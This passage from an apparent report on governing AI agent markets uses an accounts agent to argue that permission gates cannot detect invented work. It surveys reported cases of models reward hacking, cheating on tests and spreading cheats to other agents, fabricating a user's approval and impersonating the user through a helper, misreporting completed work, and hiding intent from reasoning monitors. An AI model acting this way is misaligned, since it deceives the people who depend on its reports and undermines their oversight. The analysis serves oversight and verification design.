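Here p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from dividing the market. In the example, Δπ is about 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a firm that weighs one round's gain against one fine will comply only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A 75% fine lowers that threshold to 26%.

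Some support for this comes from simpler software. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation of learning algorithms that set prices. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average rose.

### Exclusion and cheap new identities

Exclusion is the heaviest sanction a market can impose. Idowu and colleagues distinguish three degrees: keeping an agent away from valuable deals, removing it for a fixed time, and barring it permanently. Human institutions use the same kinds of sanctions. The World Bank, for example, barred Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project.

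An operator can copy an agent, change it slightly and register it again at almost no cost, whereas a construction company cannot easily become a different company. Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has defined how much a model must change before it counts as a new agent. If a barred operator can return the next day, S shrinks to roughly one day's profit, so exclusion deters very little.

Microsoft's toolkit only partly addresses this. An agent can't escape a low score by creating helper agents, because under the draft the parent's ceiling limits theirs. But Microsoft's calibration guide requires an agent that falls below 300 to be investigated and registered again. It then restarts at its initial score, which is 600 if it has a verified sponsor, whereas an agent that a person reinstates after quarantine gets only 300. If an operator skips the investigation and registers the same software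 under another sponsor's name, it also gets 600.

A market would do better to attach an agent's record, and any exclusion, to a verified operator instead of to the agent. It can also discourage participants from abandoning a bad record and starting again by giving every newcomer low spending limits or asking for a deposit, though these measures burden honest newcomers too.

### Registration as a condition of dealing

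Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that markets for agents will need official identities, as markets for people did. Traders in a small community knew each other, but as trade and cities grew, people began to deal with strangers, and legal identity developed. Institutions such as credit rating agencies could not work without legal identity, and AI agents have no equivalent yet.

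A register achieves little if nobody consults it, so *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to present credentials, and requiring businesses to check them. Banks and payment systems could refuse unregistered agents. The credential would not normally have to reveal the principal to the other party, as long as investigators could identify the principal later.

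Registration makes it easier to find whoever is responsible after something goes wrong, but it does not control what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) criticises the EU's register of high-risk AI systems on this ground, because the register does not tie a system's entry to its behaviour while running. In the case of the accounts agent, the company could use a registration number to find out whom to pursue over a false payment, but the gate would still have to enforce the daily limit.

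### Borders between agent and human economies

Some researchers want to design whole economies for agents, with controlled links to the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability, the ease with which activity and resources pass between the two, as the most important thing to control. They warn that society may drift into a highly permeable arrangement that nobody chose. A related proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, calls for lasting cryptographic identities, tamper-resistant records of activity, and contracts that software can check.

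Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* describes permeability in terms of six "gates" that society could open, close or make conditional: access to legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. These gates are rules about access to institutions, unlike the software gate that checks each tool call. The accounts agent needs limited access to finance so it can pay registered suppliers, but it does not need the right to own assets or take on other work.

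Donnat argues that the risk of opening one gate depends on whether the others are open. An agent that can make payments is more worrying if it can also earn its own money and buy computing power with it. The legal gate comes first, because without it there is no recognised participant to which the other rules can apply. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment. A serious obstacle, according to Donnat, is that no single actor controls how open the whole system is. Firms gain an advantage by giving their agents more freedom, and institutions face similar pressure to let agents in.

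A market's operator can also monitor only what happens inside that market. Two sellers could compete on one platform and compensate each other on another, and neither platform's records would show the arrangement. This lowers p in the deterrence condition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns of a related problem in its *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), that failures can emerge when different organisations' agents interact. Platforms could catch more of this by sharing records, but their customers would lose some privacy.

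### Who controls admission

Strict admission rules can cause the collusion that a market's operator is trying to prevent. Idowu and colleagues list high barriers to entry among the conditions that make collusion easier, because restrictive or opaque eligibility rules can leave a small group of insiders who can coordinate. They cite French mobile telephony, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched their own low-cost brands.

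Agent markets could develop the same problem through trust scores. If every buyer demands a score of 700 and newcomers start at 500, established agents face little new competition, even if a newcomer would do better work. The danger is greater if the company that runs the market also sells agents there, since it could set the threshold just above its rivals' scores or suspend them on weak evidence. Publishing the rules in advance, as in the Cournot experiment, would let outsiders check whether the market follows them. The rules could still be unfair, so an excluded operator should also be able to appeal to somebody who doesn't compete with it.

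## Why an authorised agent can still deliver dishonest or defective work

Suppose the company's accounts agent comes from a registered operator, has an excellent trust score, and works behind a gate that never makes a mistake. It pays only registered suppliers, pays each less than 10,000 a day, and submits a ledger and a report stating that all 1,000 invoices match the delivery records. The agent may still have invented some of those matches. The gate cannot rule this out, because careful work and invented work can consist of the same permitted actions.

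### The argument in five steps

During a run r, the gate observes o(r), which consists of the tool calls, their arguments, and any other data the operator's code passes to it.

1. The gate's verdict on each action depends only on what it has observed so far.
2. There is a run h with a true reconciliation and a run d with a partly invented one, such that o(h) = o(d).
3. The gate therefore gives the same verdicts in both runs.
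4. If it lets all of h through, it lets all of d through. If it blocks something in d, it blocks the same thing in h.
5. So no rule based on those observations can stop every defective run without also stopping some honest work.

A gate that decides at random does no better. If it lets both runs through with probability p, its miss rate on d is p and its false-block rate on h is 1 − p, so the two always add up to 100%. In Ray's similar argument about payments that are "eventually confirmed", the gate has to decide before the evidence exists, whereas here the agent may already have written the false entry, but nothing available to the gate reveals it.

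A gate that receives only the names and arguments of tool calls can receive identical data from a run with a true ledger entry and a run with a false one. For example, a packaging supplier charges 4,000 for 40 pallets of cartons on invoice 417. The agent opens the invoice, the order and the delivery record, pays the 4,000, and enters "40 pallets received" in the ledger. The delivery record shows 40 pallets in one run and 31 in another, but the agent makes the same calls with the same arguments both times.

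The operator can separate these two runs by passing the delivery record to the gate and having ordinary code compare the quantities. But this comparison can't detect an error in the delivery record itself. If the lorry brought only 31 pallets and a warehouse clerk signed for 40 without counting, every document, tool call and ledger entry is the same as in a run where all 40 arrived. The ledger is then false, although the agent has done nothing wrong in either run.

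An agent can also misreport its own method. Suppose that in each of two runs, its report states that it compared the product descriptions on the invoice and the order. A language model needs no tool call to compare two descriptions it has already opened. In the first run it compares them, and in the second it just writes "descriptions match". If they do match, the ledger is correct in both runs, but the second report is false because the agent never made the comparison.

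Many defective runs leave signs. Suppose 40% of them skip a delivery record and the rest look exactly like honest runs. A gate can catch that 40% without blocking any honest work. To catch 70%, it would also have to block half of the remaining defective runs, and because it can't tell these from honest runs, it would block half of the honest runs too.

### Fraud by people with permission

Accountants knew long before AI agents existed that authorised users can commit fraud and make errors. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, pointed out that military security was mainly about who may read what, whereas businesses worry more about fraud and error. Irvine's *Security for Automated Information Systems* gives the example of an authorised user "cooking" the financial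 records, perhaps with several accomplices.

The first of Clark and Wilson's two main protections is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping does this by requiring two matching entries for each payment. A gate in front of a ledger tool can enforce this rule exactly, but a record of a delivery that never happened can still be consistent with the rest of the books.

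The other protection, separation of duty, deals with that problem. Different people place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The computer can't check what arrives at the warehouse, so the company relies on several people with no shared interest in a false record. An employee who wants to pay for goods that never arrived then needs the warehouse clerk's help, and the protection fails if the clerk agrees.

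Separation of duty is weaker when copies of one model fill all four roles. Mittal (2026) observes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a majority can be confidently wrong together. The person who counts the pallets is probably a better check on the accounts agent than a second agent that reads the same delivery record.

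### Hidden effort

Economists study the same problem as hidden action, meaning that the principal can observe the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) asks when an extra piece of evidence is worth using in a contract. Let a be the agent's effort, x the result and y the extra evidence. The evidence is worthless if the probability of observing x and y together splits into two factors:

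f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) × h(x, y)

The second factor doesn't depend on effort, so once the principal knows the result, y gives no further information about how hard the agent worked. If the formula doesn't split this way, a contract that uses y can do better than one that ignores it.

A log entry showing that a payment was within the limit doesn't help distinguish careful agents from careless ones, because both produce the same entry. The number of delivery records the agent opened is some evidence of care, since a careless agent may open fewer.

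A language model earns no wage, so the hidden effort is often that of the operator, who decides which model to run and how much computing time to spend. Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that reviews a contract and delegates the clauses on indemnification, or who compensates whom for losses. The second agent advertises skill in indemnification but runs on a smaller, cheaper model. It returns a well-written summary that is wrong, and no error message flags the mistake. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. Mittal's paper is conceptual, and the 85% is an illustration.

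*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, extended the theory to jobs with several parts. Suppose a worker earns one bonus for speed and another for care, and finds both equally tiring. The worker will put all the extra effort into whichever pays more. If nobody can measure care, the employer can't reward it, and any bonus for speed draws effort away from it. This helps explain why many employers pay a fixed salary and rely on the work people do without a bonus.

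Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. It has no obvious equivalent of a fixed salary, which a worker receives whatever the score. If the score leaves out something the principal wants, training can favour outputs that raise the score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a common form, the model writes code to pass a particular test instead of solving the problem.

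### Work that the buyer cannot judge afterwards

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence qualities" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for qualities that a buyer can't cheaply judge even after the purchase. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the repair was necessary. Goods and services with such qualities are now called credence goods.

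Reconciliation is partly a credence good, meaning that customers can't fully judge its quality even after the work is done. The company will notice at once if the ledger doesn't balance, and an unpaid supplier will complain within weeks. But a supplier that delivered 31 pallets and was paid for 40 has no reason to complain, so errors in the suppliers' favour can stay hidden for years. A company that judges its accounts agent by the number of complaints would prefer an agent that overpays. Operators also find it hard to charge more for careful work if customers can't recognise it, a problem economists call the market for lemons.

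### Writing quality into the policy

One reply to the five-step argument is to add rules about quality. The company could allow a payment only if the invoice matches the receiving record on quantity and the order on price. If the gate has all three documents, it can enforce this rule exactly, and it would have stopped the payment for 40 pallets when the record showed 31.

The gate can check whatever the company can define precisely and compute from records the gate holds. But those records may be false, and matching them often requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether "NGP Ltd" is the same firm as "Northgate Packaging", or whether two part-deliveries and a credit note add up to a single invoice. The company uses an agent largely because nobody could write exact rules for such cases. If an exact rule covers the whole decision, an ordinary program could make it without a model.

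The operator can write "the report must be accurate" in the policy, but then the gate needs a judge to interpret that rule, and the judge will miss some inaccurate reports and block some accurate ones. Even a perfect judge can't distinguish between two runs that give it the same evidence. Microsoft's toolkit does not check whether the content of a permitted call is made up, and Microsoft advises developers to validate results in the agent's application code.

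### Making a passed check a condition of delivery

It is better to check the finished work and have the gate hold it until it passes. The gate can enforce this with certainty because "deliver nothing that has not passed the check" is a safety property, but it will still let through dishonest or defective work that the check misses.

Repeated attempts can weaken it. Suppose the check catches 90% of defective reconciliations, and the agent can change something and resubmit up to ten times. If the check's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that a defective reconciliation eventually passes is:

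1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The gate can limit the number of attempts, but then some honest agents that need several corrections will fail.

Making delivery depend on a check can also change what the agent does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 agents in teams who weren't told this and had no teammates' work to read, 4 cheated.

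The accounts agent could face a similar choice. Suppose a check requires a delivery record number for every invoice, and one of the 1,000 invoices is for legal advice, which has no delivery record. The agent could honestly report the problem, or it could dishonestly pass the check by entering the number of another delivery.

### Prescribing the process

The company could instead specify the steps the agent must take. A gate such as VIGIL, which checks whether required steps have happened, can block payment of an invoice until the agent has opened that invoice, its order and its delivery record. This prevents the run in which the agent opens only 700 delivery records but claims to have checked 1,000.

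The gate doesn't establish that the agent used the records it opened. The company can move a step out of the model and into ordinary code, for example by having a program read and compare both quantities. The gate can then verify that step. However, the model still has to judge supplier names and part-deliveries, and a rigid process will block legitimate invoices that don't fit it, such as the one for legal advice.

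Required steps can also become measured tasks of the kind Holmström and Milgrom described. If the operator scores an agent on how many records it opens, training or prompting may produce an agent that opens every record and ignores the contents.

### Asking a person to approve the work

An accountant can know things that no tool call contains. They might remember that the packaging supplier had a strike that week, or phone the warehouse and ask how many pallets arrived. Human approval can therefore stop some defective work that no gate would catch.

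This advantage disappears if the accountant reads only the agent's summary. "Invoice 417: 40 ordered, 40 received, recommend payment" reads the same whether it is true or invented, so the five-step argument applies to the accountant just as it did to the gate. To avoid this, the accountant needs evidence from a source the agent doesn't control. Looking up the original documents for all 1,000 invoices would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, and the company would then have little reason to use an agent.

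A persuasive summary can mislead even somebody who is looking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations sounded so honest that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. But the numbers in the model's code differed slightly from the ones it claimed to use, and the difference changed what the solution did.

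An agent can fabricate the approval it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a case from the company's internal use. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 passed it by inventing a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. In another case, a helper agent refused to post a code review without an order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new helper and gave it an instruction that began "I am", followed by the user's name. A separate safeguard blocked that command.

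Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it examined. Still, an approval relayed by the agent is only the agent's report of an approval, so the accountant should approve payments in a system the agent cannot write to.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument proves that if two runs produce the same observations, no gate, judge, accountant, auditor or anything else that decides from those observations alone can treat them differently. Telling the runs apart requires more evidence, and extra computing power is no substitute. Each of the four replies works to the extent that it adds new evidence or makes a hidden step observable.

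Someone who checks the work later can use evidence that wasn't available to the gate before the action. A stock count next month might find nine pallets missing, which would distinguish the two runs that looked the same on the day of the payment, but by then the supplier would already have the money.

Step 2 requires only that a defective run be possible, so the argument would hold even for an agent that never invented anything. It gives no information about how often agents invent things.

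### How often agents misreport their work

Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training tasks in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several models had in common, the classifier flagged 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models compared. Rates for newer models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, and Mythos 5.1 had 0.18%, or about one task in 550. The classifier was built to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

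In another test, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering digest of what Anthropic published about its June release. The Sonnet 4.6 rate is about 140 times the rate at which Anthropic's classifier flagged that model in training, but the two figures come from different tasks and probably count different things. Both rates fell sharply in newer models, but neither is an estimate of how often an accounts agent will misreport a reconciliation.

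### How often agents game their tests

Anthropic also used a classifier model to look for cheating during training, meaning attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and received a reward for it about 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of cases for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

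The results were worse for tasks in which the model operates ordinary software through a screen, as an accounts agent might. In a new set of these tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward hacked about 15% of the time, for example by searching for answer files. Anthropic then audited its training tasks of this kind and found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

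Independent tests have found even higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, using methods such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from a file in the test system.

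Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The difference may come partly from the tasks and models and partly from how carefully people read the runs, so an operator that reports little cheating may not have looked closely.

The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the stricter prompt than without it. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, so an operator who forbids one shortcut should expect some agents to find another.

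### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

A company may use several agents that share a record of finished work. Vaid's November 2026 study tested what happens when that record contains a cheat. It consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Most of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The record was a file with the code each teammate had submitted and, in most experiments, a label that read "accepted" or "rejected".

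The following results come from several of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the cheat in the record cheated too. Rejecting bad work protects its intended recipient but leaves it in the record, where other agents can copy it.

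Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label made such a difference. The second is that a teammate's cheat in the record showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which correct code always failed. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. To look for permission inside a model, Vaid measured the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed). An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label acts as permission.

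The effect partly persisted after the original task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work to read. The cheating rate was 70% among agents that had read an accepted cheat during the first problem and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. An operator might therefore limit the effect by starting a new session for each batch of invoices, though nobody has tested this on accounting work.

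Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each could read the previous, unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

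Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and delivering an honest agent's warning to the team before the system accepts the work.

The effect was large for every OpenAI model tested and for two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. But the same model cheated in about 30% of runs in peralice's tests. Vaid also mentions a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

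All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. We don't know whether an invented match in a shared ledger would spread the same way. But the conditions are similar enough to worry about, because several accounting agents could read each other's entries and an automatic check could mark a false entry as accepted.

### Deception and plain error

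A false report is deception if the model had contradicting information and made the claim anyway, and an error if the model got the fact wrong. Either can produce the sentence "40 pallets received" and cost the company the same 900.

Many false reports are probably errors. Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for a fluent, well-formed answer that is false and gives no sign of doubt, and treats it as a sincere report of a mistaken belief. This description fits the FinBalance results, in which models summarised their own ledger entries incorrectly. An agent can also stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice for when the model's turn ends before the work is done. An agent that reconciles 600 of 1,000 invoices and reports 600 has delivered incomplete work honestly. If it reports 1,000, the report is false, but the company still has to find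 out why.

The published rates don't show how much of the problem is deception. Anthropic's "Lying about its own work" classifier tests for a contradiction between the agent's report and its actions, which an honest mistake can also produce. Some individual cases are better evidence of deception. For example, an invented quotation that gets past an approval check is hard to explain as a simple mistake. Anthropic's analyses of its models' internal activity also found signs of "knowing fabrication" in both Mythos 5.1 and earlier models.

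A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating and its causes, but not reliably. Some of Vaid's agents wrote that they copied earlier cheats because those had been accepted, yet Vaid cautions that such reasoning can leave out the real causes. Punishing models for what they write can make their reasoning less reliable. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Vaid describes, used a monitor that checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model under strong training kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

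Sometimes an agent misleads a customer because its operator told it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A company that hires an agent from an outside operator normally can't read the operator's instructions. If those instructions include "always tell the customer that every invoice has been checked", the agent may tell the company this even when it is false.

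A second agent built on a different model may catch an honest mistake, as long as it doesn't make the same one. But if the first agent adapts its work to the check, the company needs evidence or tests that the agent can't anticipate.

### Improvement, and how to measure it

Newer models generally do better on these measures. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, and almost all of the cheating occurred in two test environments. OpenAI reports a similar change in a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measures whether the agent stays within its permissions, so an agent could score perfectly and still deliver an invented reconciliation.

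Some of Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 may exist only in tests. When peralice added a line to the start of a task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

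Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, analysis of the model's internal activity linked its belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

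Training may not remove the problem soon. Anthropic wrote in a later post that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. A low cheating rate on a published benchmark is encouraging, but it only shows how the model behaves in conditions it may recognise as a test. A company choosing an accounts agent will learn more by mixing some of its own old invoices, whose correct treatment it already knows, into the agent's ordinary work, with nothing in the prompt to identify them as a test.

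## Checking the delivered work

When the accounts agent delivers its ledger, the company can compare it with evidence that was unavailable to the gate, such as a bank statement or a warehouse recount. Some checks answer a narrow question with certainty, while others only estimate the answer to a broader one, such as how many of the 1,000 invoices the agent actually reconciled.

### Comparing the report with the records

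In a state check, a program reads the systems that the agent was supposed to change and compares them with the agent's report. For example, if the report lists 940 payments, the program downloads the bank statement with a credential the agent does not hold and looks for each payment by payee, amount and reference. It then lists any payment that appears in only the report or only the statement. Comparing balances isn't enough, because the closing balance would still match the report if the agent paid one supplier 4,000 twice and never paid another supplier the 4,000 it was owed.

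This check takes little effort to run once written, and it catches a common failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 customer-service conversations in which a database recorded whether the agent had done the job. In 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases, the agent told the customer it had succeeded, compared with only 3% of failed telecom cases. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could verify the result independently. Advani thinks this may explain the difference, though a single domain with this feature isn't enough to establish it.

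Feedback on individual actions is a poor substitute for checking the delivered work, because an agent can complete every action correctly and still fail the task. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed runs, and Codex in 71%. In a separate comparison, telling the agent which actions had failed lowered this rate only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

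A state check has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a run whose report is false. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, grades 477 of its 507 tasks on the final state and side effects. An agent that makes the right changes and then misdescribes them might still pass. The records themselves can also be wrong, like the delivery record that shows 40 pallets when 31 arrived.

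Giving an agent the results of a check can help it correct its work, but can also make it worse at other parts of the task. Tumpati and colleagues replayed models' bookkeeping entries through a ledger program, told the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, and let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at noticing that the source documents contradicted each other. An operator who adds this kind of feedback should measure the rest of the agent's work again.

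### Testing particular cases

If the agent delivers a program for matching invoices, the company can run it on last year's invoices and compare the results with the known matches. If the agent delivers a ledger, the company can check it against rules that every correct ledger obeys: no invoice number appears twice, debits equal credits, and no payment comes before its delivery. These tests take seconds to run, but they don't detect mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

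The best evidence about what tests miss comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems that uses automated tests to decide whether an agent's code change is correct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed those tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged, and were not told who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their judgements were noisy. After adjusting for this noise, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

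METR's agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap. According to the vendor Hyrax (2026), the best model scored 13.4% in June on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark based on what maintainers would merge.

A superficial repair can also pass a narrow test. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on fixing security flaws in programs. The usual test replays the one input that made the program crash, and the top three agents passed it more than 97% of the time. When the test included other inputs that triggered the same flaw, their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. Only about half of their repairs also preserved the program's normal behaviour. In an earlier benchmark, an agent added a check where a program crashed but left the faulty code elsewhere unchanged.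 The program no longer crashed on that input, but it could silently compute with the wrong data.

Writing more tests catches more faulty changes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), additional tests rejected 264 of 484 changes that had wrongly passed, but missed the other 220. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular solution may reject other valid ones.

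Passing every test does not prove that code is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a search for inputs that would show that 79 suspect repairs were wrong. The search found such inputs for 39 repairs, and the other 40 might have been right or wrong.

### Proving that the work meets a specification

A proof can cover every case. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the work must satisfy. The agent then delivers the work with a proof that it meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof, so the company doesn't have to trust the agent or understand the proof.

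The specification for a program that matches invoices with deliveries might require that it never assign one delivery to two invoices. Tests could check this on a thousand lists of invoices and deliveries, but a proof covers every possible list. But a program that matches nothing also meets this specification, so the company must add that the program finds a match whenever one exists. To do that, it needs an exact definition of a match.

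Writing the specification is therefore much of the work, and any mistake in it carries over to the guarantee. A specification for a ledger can refer only to records, so no proof can establish how many pallets are in the warehouse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats mathematical proofs and formally verified code as work that a principal can delegate without trusting the agent. It puts open-ended research, which requires either trust or expensive supervision, at the other extreme. Reconciliation falls between the two.

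### When checking is cheaper than doing

Suppose the company finds an old payment of 18,430 that covered some of a supplier's 30 invoices, and nobody knows which. Trying every combination would take more than a billion sums (2^30), but checking a proposed answer takes only one.

Still, the right total doesn't prove that the answer is correct. If the 30 invoices add up to 60,000, there are only about 6 million possible totals, counted to the cent, so on average about 180 combinations of invoices share each total. The accountant would need the note that came with the payment to know which invoices it was meant to cover.

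Checking saves no work if the checker has to repeat the task, as when a second person recounts the pallets. Checking that something is absent can also take a lot of work. An accountant can confirm that two invoices are duplicates by opening both, but confirming that the 1,000 invoices contain no duplicates means ruling out 499,500 pairs. A program can do this instantly if duplicates always have the same number, but not if a supplier has reissued an invoice with a new number and different wording.

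Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until each part can be verified with an available check. The accounts agent could record the exact order line and delivery line for every match, so that a program can compare the quantities. It could separately list the matches that depended on judgement, such as those where two supplier names seem to belong to one firm, so that an accountant knows where to look.

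### Repeating the work and comparing answers

Another way to check an answer is to have several agents do the same task separately. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract in eight steps, with five agents on each step. All five agreed on the first six steps. On the seventh they split four to one because one had added up a column incorrectly. The system brought in more agents, and the vote became eight to one. It found an overcharge of $234.18.

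This takes at least five times as much computing, and voting helps only if some of the agents get the right answer. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the best model by this measure solved 21.5% of the accounting tasks at least once in eight attempts and got the other 78.5% wrong every time.

If agents report different totals, that is strong evidence of a mistake, since the totals can't both be right. But agents may also share the same error, so matching totals are much weaker evidence that the work is correct.

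### Why agents often make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers examine false ledger entries. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the first checker misses 10% of the false entries, the second misses 5%, and their errors are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, five times as many. In the worst case, the first checker misses everything the second one misses, so 5% get past both, the same as with the second checker alone.

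Choosing more accurate checkers matters more than using models from different developers, which does little to stop two checkers from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on factual claims, using programs that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

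Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel helps. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

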